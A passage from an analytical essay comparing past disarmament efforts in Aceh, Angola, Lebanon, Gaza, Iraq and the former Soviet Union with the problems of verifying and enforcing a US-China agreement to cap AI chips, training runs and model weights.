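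Turkey's demand that the PKK surrender every weapon could cause trouble because nobody can prove that a group has given up its last rifle. Turkish officials could sincerely doubt the PKK's declaration for years, or use the doubt as an excuse. An agreement on AI chips that eased export controls only after China had declared every chip would have the same problem. Agreeing on a number of chips, based on manufacturers' sales records, would allow a round to end.

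Indonesia's tolerance of a few hundred missing rifles would be harder to copy, though. The rifles did not threaten the country, but a 1 percent shortfall in the world's declared chips would be enough to break any of the proposed caps within months.

### Halve the stocks or equalise them?

Matched steps are harder to describe when the two sides have different amounts to give up, as the United States and China do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States has 60 units of AI chips and China has 20, where a unit is 100,000 H100s. The last two columns show how long each country would need to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP with all its chips running together at full speed.

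| Rule | US stock | Chinese stock | Ratio | US time | Chinese time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 60 | 20 | 3 to 1 | 2.0 days | 5.9 days |
| Both halve their stocks | 30 | 10 | 3 to 1 | 3.9 days | 11.7 days |
| Equal ceiling of 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 to 1 | 5.9 days | 5.9 days |

Halving both countries' compute keeps the American advantage at three to one, although it looks fair because each gives up the same share. If the agreement also stops new production, that advantage becomes permanent. The American head start in a race to break the cap doubles, from 3.9 days to 7.8, because every run takes twice as long. China would be accepting inferiority by treaty while it builds its own chip industry and hopes to catch up.

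An equal ceiling of 20 would remove the head start, but the United States would give up 40 units and China none. American officials would have to explain to voters and companies why they gave up a lead and got nothing visible in return. They would also worry more about cheating, because they would no longer have a reserve to fall back on.

The Washington Naval Treaty suggests that a fixed ratio breeds resentment. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Many Japanese officers found this humiliating, and Japan left the treaty system in 1936.

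A compromise of 40 and 20 would cut the American head start to 2.9 days without requiring China to give up anything, so Washington would want something else in exchange. Aceh is a useful precedent because the two sides traded different kinds of concessions. GAM gave up its guns and its claim to independence, while Indonesia withdrew troops and granted revenue and political rights. China could offer inspections of its chip factories, which outsiders otherwise know least about, and the United States could offer looser export controls or access to monitored computing.

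Cuts also make hidden chips more important, so deeper cuts require better inspections. If China hid 5 units in addition to its declared 20, the United States would still be ahead by 60 to 25. After both cut their declared stocks to a tenth, the United States would have 6 units and China 7, counting the hidden ones. The United States could hide chips as well, but the side that starts behind gains more from the same hidden amount.

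Part of this argument doesn't apply to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because both countries would keep their chips in monitored sites and face the same limit on training. The ratio would still matter if the deal collapsed, since the United States could restart with three times as much computing power.

### Who should go first

The draft sets a single 120-day deadline for bringing all large clusters under monitoring. On the Aceh model, the United States and China would instead do this in four rounds, with 15 American units and 5 Chinese units in each. Inspectors would verify each round before the next began.

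It would be safer for the United States to move first in each round, the reverse of the order in Aceh. After its first move, it would have 45 unmonitored units to China's 20. In the last round, moving first would briefly leave the United States with no unmonitored units while China still had 5, whereas if China moved first, it would briefly have none while the United States still had 15.

This reduces the commitment problem but doesn't remove it. Walter's objection that small steps still lead to a moment of weakness applies more strongly when the parties destroy what they give up than when they only let inspectors watch it.

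Disputes would be harder to settle than in Aceh. Under the draft treaty, both members of the council must agree on any new decision, so an argument about whether a batch of chips counts could block the next round indefinitely. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept binding rulings from a foreign diplomat on the whole agreement. They might accept such rulings on narrow technical questions, such as whether a chip works or how fast it is, especially if they had chosen the arbiter together.

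### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Neither government has come close to negotiating any of this. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met twice in the autumn, after the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* and other calls to slow the most advanced AI development. The reported results include no limit on training runs or chips.

At the White House in September, Xi urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

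They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The news aggregator BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It did not specify them, and an aggregator is weak evidence for the wording of a diplomatic agreement.

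A Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), gives better evidence of what the meeting produced. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI. A week later Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. It would also be very hard to check, because an inspector can count chips but cannot easily establish whether an officer made a decision or just approved what a machine recommended.

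Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations can rent. Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That position is hard to reconcile with an equal ceiling, and perhaps with halving too.

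### Trade pressure, and reasons to doubt a deal

The legal scholar Peter Salib has argued for using trade pressure to bring about an agreement. Applied to Walter's problem, trade would supply the penalty that no outside guarantor can impose on a great power. Trade in goods between the two countries is worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so each could punish a refusal to join, or a violation, without using force.

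The trade concessions now under discussion are too small for that. The two governments have proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each other. Even if the cuts were worth 10 percent of that value, each side would stand to lose only about $3 billion a year, while four American companies planned to spend up to about $740 billion on capital investment in 2026. A threat large enough to matter would have to cover most of the trade between the two countries. It would also hurt the country that made it, and China could retaliate by restricting the rare earths that American manufacturers need.

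Offering chips might work better than threatening tariffs, since the United States already controls chips that China has wanted. But China has placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy with a licence, as it tries to build its own. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind. If he is wrong, American chips will stop being useful for bargaining quite soon.

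There are other reasons not to expect a cap. Trump opposes regulation on principle, and Xi has called for human control, but this has not committed China to foreign inspections. Both governments may believe that a lead in AI would be decisive, which Daley considers a strong reason to stay out of monitoring. Indonesia could sign because it was certain to remain stronger than GAM, but neither the US nor China can be certain of remaining stronger than the other.

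Still, Aceh's third accord succeeded two years after the second collapsed, which is a reason not to treat a failed negotiation as final. The second had at least let the parties practise talking and monitoring. The incident channel could give the two governments similar practice if they use it, for example to report a stolen model or explain an unusual training run. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but tariffs may take up much of that meeting.

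## Angola: cheating, breakout and the response

Indonesia could have sent its troops back into Aceh if the rebels there had cheated. The rebels in Angola did cheat, under two agreements in a row. UN observers saw much of the cheating, but other governments took years to respond effectively, and they might have only days to respond to a forbidden AI training run.

### Two armies and 350 observers

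Angola's government, run by the MPLA party, had fought the rebel movement UNITA since independence from Portugal in 1975. In May 1991 the two sides signed an agreement at Bicesse, in Portugal, to gather their troops in camps, merge some of them into one army of 50,000, and hold elections the next year.

The parties were meant to police themselves through a joint commission. The UN sent about 350 unarmed military observers to a country more than twice the size of France, and they had no power to give orders. The mission's head, Margaret Anstee, compared the job to flying a jumbo jet with fuel for a much smaller plane.

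The observers could see that disarmament was failing. Shortly before the election, UN counts suggested that fewer than half of the government's troops and about a quarter of UNITA's had been demobilised, and the new joint army had fewer than 10,000 men. The government had also built up a paramilitary police force. The vote still went ahead on schedule, on 29 and 30 September 1992.

President José Eduardo dos Santos won 49.6 percent of the vote and UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, 40.1 percent, so the two should have faced each other in a second round, but it never took place. Savimbi alleged fraud, although the UN judged the vote generally free and fair. UNITA's generals left the joint army within days, and its troops began seizing towns. At the end of October, government forces and armed civilians killed large numbers of UNITA supporters in the capital, Luanda.

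UNITA could return to war within weeks because its units were still together. By 1993 it held perhaps two-thirds of the country. The killings in Luanda made the next agreement harder to keep. Amnesty International's *Angola* (1996) found that four years after the killings, as the UN was preparing to leave, each side still feared they would be repeated.

### The soldiers UNITA sent to the camps

By late 1994 the government was winning. It signed a second agreement, the Lusaka Protocol, only under heavy diplomatic pressure, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Lusaka Peace Process*. Savimbi refused to sign in person and left it to a subordinate, Eugenio Manuvakola, who later said UNITA had detained him for his part in it. The government's chief of staff, João de Matos, said openly that only Savimbi's total defeat could ensure peace.

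The UN had sent too few people in 1991. This time it authorised up to 7,000 troops, about 20 times the earlier number of military observers. UNITA was supposed to send more than 60,000 soldiers to camps and hand over their weapons.

UNITA was slow to start. In one province it promised 500 men to put up tents for the camps and sent 80, according to Angola Peace Monitor (1995), a campaigners' newsletter. By the end of 1996 the UN had registered about 70,000 people, more than the target. But many were boys, old men or civilians whom UNITA had rounded up, and many of the weapons handed in were old or broken. Savimbi kept his best units and equipment out of the camps. More than 15,000 of the registered men then left, possibly to join those units, according to Angola Peace Monitor's *Military threat remains despite United Nations optimistic face* (1996).

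UNITA met the UN's headcount target with people it could spare. A country could likewise meet a quota of AI chips with its slowest ones, unless the quota was measured in H100-equivalents.

### Reports without consequences

A Joint Commission received reports of violations. The UN chaired it, the government and UNITA were members, and the United States, Russia and Portugal were observers. According to Human Rights Watch, reports piled up there because the UN had little wish to publicise them. In May 1997 UNITA supporters assaulted the head of UNITA's own delegation while he was on official business. Although the attack was filmed, the UN did nothing to bring the attackers to justice. *UN Peacekeepers Turn A Blind Eye On Abuses* (Sayagues, 1999) reported the same criticism.

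Both the government and UNITA kept buying arms in breach of the agreements, according to the earlier Human Rights Watch report *Between War and Peace*, and a UN arms embargo on UNITA, in place since 1993, went unenforced. A UN official who denounced one side would have had to denounce both, and might have been blamed for wrecking the peace. The mission also had a planned departure date. These reasons plausibly explain the mission's silence but don't excuse it.

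The dates show how slowly the pressure built.

| Date | What UNITA had done | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | Kept some arms; 15,000 men had left the camps | Security Council dropped its threat of sanctions and confirmed that peacekeepers would leave |
| August–September 1997 | Kept territory and troops | Council threatened new sanctions, then postponed them for a month |
| October 1997 | Made no further progress | Council restricted travel by UNITA officials and closed its foreign offices |
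| March 1998 | Declared, falsely, that it had demilitarised | Government legalised UNITA as a party and appointed its nominees as governors |
| July 1998 | Missed repeated deadlines to hand over four strongholds | Council froze bank accounts, banned UNITA's diamond exports and cut transport links |

UNITA was rewarded for the false declaration of March 1998 before anyone had verified it. Human Rights Watch judged that the July sanctions worked better as a moral statement than as a way to change UNITA's conduct. They also came late. Global Witness, a campaign group, estimated in 1998 that UNITA had earned about $3.7 billion from diamonds since 1992. Angola Peace Monitor (1997) reported claims that diamonds from UNITA areas were being flown to Togo despite sanctions. Full-scale war resumed in December 1998.

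### How the war ended

At first, force worked no better for the government. In early October 1999, Fisher-Thompson (1999) reported in *Angola Mired in Military Standoff, Human Rights Expert Says* that the government's third major offensive of the year had failed. Within weeks, the army captured Andulo and Bailundo, two of the four strongholds that UNITA had refused to hand over.

Sanctions were also becoming harder to evade. Robert Fowler, the Canadian ambassador who chaired the UN's sanctions committee, had investigators trace who was buying UNITA's diamonds and selling it arms and fuel. In March 2000 they publicly accused the sitting presidents of Togo and Burkina Faso of helping UNITA evade sanctions. Governments and diamond traders began to require certificates of origin. UNITA then had fewer buyers and less fuel, but it was also losing territory and mines, so it is hard to say how much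 the sanctions contributed to these shortages.

The government army cut UNITA off from food by forcing people out of the countryside, and by the end of the war roughly four million Angolans had fled their homes. Government soldiers killed Savimbi on 22 February 2002. His generals signed a ceasefire on 4 April, and about 80,000 UNITA fighters went to the camps, this time including its real army. UNITA was allowed to continue as a political party and became the main opposition.

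Angola therefore supports the UN's view that cantonment works best after one side has clearly won. It is not an encouraging model for rivals who both expect to survive. Savimbi died almost four years after the false declaration, and civilians suffered appallingly before the government won.

### Disarmament by force: Lebanon

Hezbollah, a Shia movement backed by Iran, kept its weapons when Lebanon's other militias gave up theirs after the civil war of 1975–1990. In August 2025 the government decided to limit weapons to state forces by the end of that year. The army said in January 2026 that it had finished this work in the area nearest the Israeli border, but Hezbollah refused to cooperate farther north (Cruise 2026, *Lebanon's Hezbollah Showdown Moves From the Cabinet to the Street*). On 2 March, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Hezbollah fired on Israel. The Lebanese cabinet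 banned the group's military activities that day, and Israel later invaded.

In June, Lebanon, Israel and the United States signed a framework under which Israeli forces would pull back zone by zone as inspectors verified disarmament. Hezbollah had not signed it, and its leader said the group would keep fighting until Israel left, according to Naharnet's *Lebanon's deal with Israel requires Hezbollah to disarm. That might be difficult* (2026). By then, Israeli strikes had killed more than 4,000 people in Lebanon since March. Israel says it will stay until Hezbollah disarms. It still holds about 6 percent of the country, and Hezbollah can cite this occupation as the reason it needs weapons.

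The Lebanese army is the only body that could disarm Hezbollah with domestic authority, but it is weak. According to Cruise, it has fewer than 80,000 people, who earn about 30 percent of their pre-2019 pay. Its soldiers also remember May 2008, when the government tried to dismantle Hezbollah's telephone network but gave way after Hezbollah sent gunmen into Beirut (Newsday, *Beirut roads blocked by Hezbollah supporters as Lebanon's cabinet votes*, 2026).

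The current test is a case about a truck carrying roughly half a tonne of Hezbollah's explosives. On 1 December the cabinet sent it to a state-security court that could pursue the group's leaders. Hezbollah's supporters blocked roads, and by 4 December they had clashed with security forces for four days running, while the group warned of "surprises" (Houssari 2026, *Hezbollah warns of ‘surprises’ as clashes with Lebanese army continue*). But its closest ally, the Amal party, stayed in the government and did not call its supporters onto the streets. This fits Safieddine's (2026) argument in *Disarming Hezbollah Can Only Succeed as a Domestic Process* that military means alone are unlikely to work.

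### Disarmament by force: Gaza

In Gaza, Israel has used far more force against Hamas, the Islamist movement that led the attack of 7 October 2023. A ceasefire took effect two years later. In September 2026 Israel's army chief called Hamas defeated, while military intelligence warned that it was recruiting and rebuilding (Ettinger and Ben Kimon 2026, *‘Hamas has been defeated’*). A month later Israeli officials said Hamas was stockpiling weapons and restoring tunnels, but was too weak to repeat its 2023 attack on the same scale (Eichner and Ben Kimon 2026, *What's behind Hamas's threat, and can it strike Israel?*).

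Estimates of Hamas's strength differ widely. In June, Ben Yishai (2026), in *עזה כפסע מקטסטרופה*, counted 8,000 experienced fighters and about 12,000 hasty recruits, or about 20,000 in total. Israel National News' *Hamas still has 30,000 armed terrorists, is rebuilding its arsenal* (2026) puts the total at 30,000. The two figures may cover different people, and the Israeli press is not a neutral observer. Anyone who later tries to certify that Hamas has disarmed will need a better baseline.

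On 30 July the US-led Board of Peace announced that Hamas had accepted a roadmap for giving up its weapons. Under the text published by the Center for Israel Education (2026), an international committee must certify each phase before the next begins, and Israel withdraws as disarmament proceeds. A Palestinian committee would store the weapons inside Gaza, and none would go to Israel. Axios' *Trump touts "historic" agreement to disarm Hamas, rebuild Gaza* (2026) gave an expected timeline of seven to eight months.

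Disagreement over who should act first hindered the plan. An Israeli official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that complete disarmament was a precondition for any process, whereas Hamas wanted Israel to start withdrawing first. Israel also objected to Qatar and Turkey helping with verification and wanted to keep the right to strike areas it had handed over, according to Chatham House's *By agreeing to disarm, Hamas is trying to call Israel’s bluff* (2026). Israeli officials disliked storage in Gaza because the weapons would remain within Hamas's reach. American officials could raise the same objection to a draft treaty that leaves Chinese chips in China.

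Four months later, little had changed. On 29 November Israel agreed to admit a first pilot of an international force, with troops from Morocco and Uganda, but Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that Israel had cleared them only to disarm Hamas. Under the roadmap, the force would instead separate Israeli troops from Palestinian areas and monitor the ceasefire. Hamas repeated its commitment to the plan, according to DeCamp's *Hamas Says It’s Committed to US-Backed Disarmament Proposal* (2026), published on Antiwar.com, which opposes US military intervention. The Board's envoy blamed both sides for the delay, while Israel's prime minister blamed Hamas, according to AsiaOne's *Board of Peace officials brief Trump and UN on Gaza developments* (2026).

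Force has so far weakened both groups without producing a verified count of what they have left, but both efforts are unfinished, so they cannot prove that force fails. Angola's army eventually controlled the ground and offered UNITA a political future, whereas Israel controls only part of each territory and neither group trusts what would follow its disarmament.

### Response faster than breakout

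For an AI agreement, a response comes in time only if

time to detect + time to judge + time to act < breakout time

In 1997, the Security Council imposed sanctions on UNITA about two months after threatening them. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at full speed could finish five runs of 10^26 FLOP, at 12 days each.

Solving the breakout formula for cluster size gives the largest cluster that other states could still stop. The table assumes that the chips run at full speed and counts time from the start of the run.

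| Total time to respond | Largest cluster stoppable before 10^24 FLOP | Largest cluster stoppable before 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1,700 H100s | 167,000 H100s |
| 30 days | 390 | 39,000 |
| 60 days | 195 | 19,500 |

Inspectors in a declared data centre might notice a forbidden run, or their own expulsion, within hours. Governments would then spend almost the whole response time judging and acting. If they need 60 days for that, a declared site with 100,000 working chips is too dangerous at either level, however good the monitoring. They could make it safer by removing the switches that connect the chips or by deciding faster. At a hidden site, detection itself may take months.

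Most ordinary penalties work too slowly to stop a prohibited AI training run. Sanctions took years to hurt UNITA, and a trade threat has to deter the violator before the run begins. Cutting the power or destroying the equipment would stop the run in time, if someone were willing to order it.

### The draft treaty's ladder

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes both kinds of response. It begins with requests for explanation and challenge inspections, then moves to ordinary pressure such as sanctions and visa bans. The most severe responses are "protective actions". If there were credible evidence that anyone was building superintelligence or was about to, members could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy the facility by military force. They could take these actions against countries outside the treaty as well as members.

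Under the draft, members could not use these actions as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. They would have to avoid unnecessary harm and stop once the danger had passed. Such limits are hard to enforce from outside. For example, Israel and Hamas both accept that attacks should stop under their ceasefire, yet Israel justifies its continued strikes as self-defence. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of states that never joined it, and the UN Charter forbids force against them except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval.

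The escalation ladder might be credible against a small country. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to be able to suppress other projects, and the two governments could probably manage this together even though they agree on little else. If either of them broke the cap, the ladder's last step would be an attack on a nuclear power, and the other might prefer to break the cap too.

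### Leaving legally

A state can also break out by withdrawing from a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it revived that notice and claimed it needed only one more day to leave. The Security Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

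Scher and colleagues would keep a right to leave but make it much harder to use. Under their draft, a departing state would give 12 months' notice and, during that time, help inspectors confirm that it could no longer build dangerous AI, including by giving up its large chip clusters. After leaving, it could face protective actions like any other outsider.

A state leaving the treaty could keep almost nothing the treaty controls, so it would in effect have to disarm first. That makes sense if superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe. A government that is unsure of the danger may refuse to sign an agreement with no safe exit, particularly if it fears that the other side will abuse its power on the council. An honest government with a grievance would observe the year's notice, but one that meant to cheat would expel the inspectors and start computing. Breaking the notice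 period therefore needs the same fast response as any other violation, and inspectors should remove parts from the largest clusters as soon as a state announces that it is leaving.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of sabotage to deter states from seeking AI dominance, without waiting for a treaty. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for dominance, its rivals would disable the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and moving, if necessary, to strikes on data centres.

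They argued that this describes the position great powers are already in, since none would accept a rival gaining a decisive lead. States could make it more stable by stating their red lines, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see enough to avoid panic. The idea avoids Walter's commitment problem in one respect, because each state keeps its own means of punishment and so nobody has to disarm or trust a promise.

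Critics doubt that the analogy with nuclear weapons holds. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can retaliate afterwards with forces that the attacker cannot destroy. Sabotage has to happen before the rival succeeds, and it relies on incomplete intelligence. A satellite can show a data centre but not how close its models are to a dangerous threshold, and a breakthrough in algorithms might not be visible at all. A state that waits for certainty may act too late, but acting sooner may start a war over an ordinary commercial project.

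The threat may also weaken as states prepare for it. They can bury data centres, spread training across sites or copy the weights of a half-trained model to safe places. If engineers mistake a covert cyberattack for a software fault, they learn nothing about the rival's resolve. An overt attack shows that resolve clearly but invites retaliation against the attacker's own data centres, or worse.

Defenders reply that deterrence does not need certainty. A government may hesitate to spend tens of billions of dollars on a cluster if there is a fair chance that a rival will wreck it. They can also cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that it is usually easier to deter someone from starting something than to compel them to give something up. Israel's threats have not made Hezbollah surrender its weapons, but that is the harder task. This defence is strongest for new, visible projects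 and weaker once developers already own the chips and every large run looks like normal business, which is roughly the situation now.

The threat of sabotage could complement a treaty by making cheating less attractive, as long as inspections gave both sides better evidence than satellites can. Without inspections, the side that thought it was falling behind would have the most reason to strike, but little information about whether it needed to.

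### Who judges a great power

In Angola the UN could have ruled that UNITA was cheating, because UNITA had no seat on the Security Council. The United States and China have permanent seats and vetoes there, and each could also block the draft treaty's council from ruling against it.

Parties to an agreement also argue over which neutral judges to choose. According to Gebeily (2026), in *Lebanon, Israel agree shortlist of countries that could send troops*, Lebanon and Israel agreed a shortlist of countries to verify Hezbollah's disarmament, and the United States was to choose from it. Israel and the United States had reportedly vetoed France. An AI agreement would face the same argument over inspectors long before anyone had broken it.

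An agreement can be written so that a veto can't block a penalty. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a single veto was enough to bring them back. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI agreement could likewise say that a suspension takes effect unless both leaders vote against it. The process would have to take days, and each government would still have to enforce the result on the other.

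A fast, automatic response will sometimes be wrong. Suppose inspectors investigate 50 suspicious power readings a year and only one comes from a forbidden run. Destroying the equipment each time would be wrong 49 times out of 50. The first automatic step should be one that a wrongly accused state can accept, such as shutting down the suspected site for a week while inspectors examine it. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost the owner of 100,000 H100s about $34 million, which the accusing side could agree to repay if it was wrong. A cheating state would probably refuse the shutdown, and other governments would find a refusal much easier to judge than a power reading.

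## Iraq and the Soviet weapons scientists: know-how and model weights

Better inspectors might have found the soldiers and weapons that UNITA kept out of the camps and used to return to war, but inspectors cannot collect what people know. An officer who hands in his rifle still remembers how to plan an ambush, and a bomb designer can take his skills to a new employer. In Iraq the American occupation dismissed an entire army at once, whereas Western governments paid Soviet weapons scientists to stay in their home countries and do other work. An AI agreement would face the same problem with researchers, and a harder one with model weights, because anyone who has them can copy them exactly.

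### Sending an army home

On 23 May 2003, six weeks after American troops took Baghdad, Paul Bremer, the American head of the occupation's Coalition Provisional Authority, abolished Iraq's armed forces, defence ministry and intelligence services. He offered one month's pay instead of a DDR programme. The authority's *Dissolution of Entities* (2003) denied any payment or pension to senior members of the ruling Baath Party. It presumed that all officers ranked colonel or above, who knew most about running a war, were senior members unless they could show otherwise.

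Former soldiers protested, and some threatened to attack the occupying forces. On 18 June American soldiers shot two of them dead at a demonstration in Baghdad, according to doc.surf's wiki page *Coalition Provisional Authority Order 2*. Bremer then agreed to pay nearly 250,000 former servicemen between $50 and $150 a month indefinitely. That would cost at most $37.5 million a month, about 1 percent of the $3.9 billion the Pentagon was then spending each month on operations in Iraq. The stipends were cheap, but they came about a month after the soldiers had lost their jobs.

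An insurgency grew that summer, and many people blame the order. Pfiffner, in *US Blunders in Iraq*, argues that the order and the purge of Baath Party members a week earlier severely undermined security, and that senior military and intelligence officers had objected. The order left trained men without work or status in a country full of badly guarded ammunition depots. Some of them used their skills against the new state. Samir al-Khlifawi, a former colonel in air-defence intelligence, later helped plan the Islamic State group's seizure of territory in Syria.

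Bremer replied that the army had already dissolved itself, because its conscripts had gone home during the invasion. Recalling it under its old commanders might also have alarmed the Shia and Kurdish Iraqis it had attacked under Saddam Hussein. Britain's official Iraq Inquiry found that some Iraqi leaders had asked Bremer on 16 May to extend the purge to the army and security services. Under the order, former soldiers could still apply to join the new army, although the party rules applied to them. The attacks kept growing after the stipends began, so lost pay cannot have been the only cause. *Occupying Iraq*, a history by the US research institute RAND, says the occupation's most striking failure was that it did not protect Iraqis from criminals and extremists.

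The purge, the order, the looting and the shortage of troops all came within a few weeks, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Biographies like al-Khlifawi's show that some dismissed officers became insurgents, but not how many. Even a hypothetical 2 percent of the 250,000 men on the payroll would have given the insurgency 5,000 trained fighters. A programme that keeps 98 percent of its people peaceful can still fail if the rest include the best planners, which makes the rule about colonels look especially unwise.

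### Paying scientists to stay

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, between 30,000 and 75,000 senior scientists worked in its weapons institutes, according to estimates in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. State funding for science then fell by three-quarters in three years. Western governments feared that impoverished scientists would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which began funding research in 1994. A sister centre opened in Kyiv.

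Teams of weapons scientists proposed civilian projects, such as cancer drugs or safer reactors. Their government had to approve each proposal and certify that they had worked on weapons. American officials then checked the science and looked for military uses. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. The centre paid senior scientists $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, straight into their bank accounts, when the average Russian worker earned about $4. It paid only after checking each quarter's financial reports. More than 600 Russian scientists worked on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, through the centre's grants.

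GAO found that of the 6,544 senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000, three-quarters worked on them for 100 days or fewer and only 207 for 200 or more. The agreements let them spend the rest of their time on weapons research for their own institutes. Auditors could not see the records of that work and had to give 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit. Four biological institutes under the Russian defence ministry never applied, so the centre did not reach some of the people who worried its donors most.

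A similar American programme had trouble working out whom it was paying. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined 97 of its projects and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists paid through them had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Some 972 were born in 1970 or later, too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. One institute that had supposedly gained 350 jobs could account for only 160 people, most of them part-time. Liberia's disarmament programme had the same weakness, because payments meant for one group attract people outside it.

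Paying scientists through their institutes also helped the institutes survive. In 2008 Congress discovered that some of these institutes were working on Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr while receiving American aid, according to an Associated Press report in Lincoln Daily News (2011). Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, said in the report that supporting the institutes had probably undone whatever good the centre did. Adriaan van der Meer, the centre's director at the time, credited the centre with building a civilian research community in Russia almost from scratch.

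Russia decided in 2010 to leave the ISTC, whose Moscow office closed in 2015. By then Russia had received about $1.5 billion, according to the ISTC's *Fact Sheet*. Russia has since accused the centre, which moved to Kazakhstan, of helping to develop biological weapons. The centre denies this and points out that Russian officials approved the biological projects. Much of the supposed evidence came from documents on the centre's own website. A body that monitored AI researchers should expect any participating government to use its records against it if relations soured.

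### Did the money work?

Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, tried to measure the effect by asking scientists what they would do. In 2002 and 2003 they surveyed more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success, and 38 percent had never applied.

The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, which summarises Ball's lecture on the results, reports that about 21 percent of the scientists would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea for work. The share was 12 percent among those with Western grants and 25 percent among those without. These two figures average 18.5 percent, a little below the reported 21, so the summary may mix slightly different groups or questions. Scientists who had worked on weapons were as willing to go as the others. Most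 of those surveyed accepted controls on weapons researchers who wanted to work abroad.

With about 300 people in each group, chance is unlikely to have produced a gap of 13 points, but the grants may not explain it either. Even before the money arrived, scientists who won Western grants were probably better connected and had more to lose by moving to Syria. The survey recorded what people said they would consider, and few had ever faced a real offer. The atomic ministry refused access to its institutes, which employed the nuclear weapons designers. The State Department programme whose effect the survey measured also paid for the survey.

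George Soros's emergency grants provide better evidence about cause and effect, although they went to basic scientists, not weapons designers. In 1993 his foundation gave $500, about a year's salary, to more than 26,000 scientists who had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988. Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, compared people just above that cutoff with otherwise very similar people just below it. The grant more than doubled publications and kept people in science, but it seems to have reduced emigration only in Moscow. A larger grant to the best scientists' research teams may even have made emigration easier by keeping team leaders productive enough to find jobs abroad. At $500 each, the individual grants cost about $13 million.

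Perhaps most of the scientists would have stayed honest anyway. Schweitzer (2000) writes in *Swords into Market Shares* that few Russian weapons scientists had sold secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. But a single exception can do great damage. The metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, and his network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan needed drawings as well as knowledge, and the Dutch still had the originals after he copied them.

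### Why handing in a file proves little

Model weights, like Khan's drawings, can be copied at almost no cost without changing the original. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, has 671 billion weights that take up roughly 700 gigabytes, so they fit on a pocket-sized drive.

If a government agrees to give up a dangerous model, inspectors can compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the file it hands over is the model its data centres were running. They can also prove that a given drive is empty by filling it with random data and reading the data back. Neither check rules out a copy on another drive. Even an honest developer may not know where every copy is, because it keeps backups, half-trained versions and working copies in each data centre that serves its users.

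Finding most of what is hidden also achieves much less with weights than with guns. If inspectors find 19 of a rebel group's 20 hidden caches, the group has lost most of its weapons, but a company that loses 19 of 20 hidden copies of a model still has the whole model. A surrender ceremony for weights would therefore be mainly symbolic, and giving inspectors the file would create another copy that somebody could steal.

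Openly released weights cannot be recalled, and they include those of some large models. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10^24, by the estimates that Scher and colleagues use. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had 8 million users in April 2025. The best open models, most of them now Chinese, are only months behind the strongest closed ones, so each month before an agreement starts adds to the weights that it cannot remove from circulation.

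### Running and retraining old models

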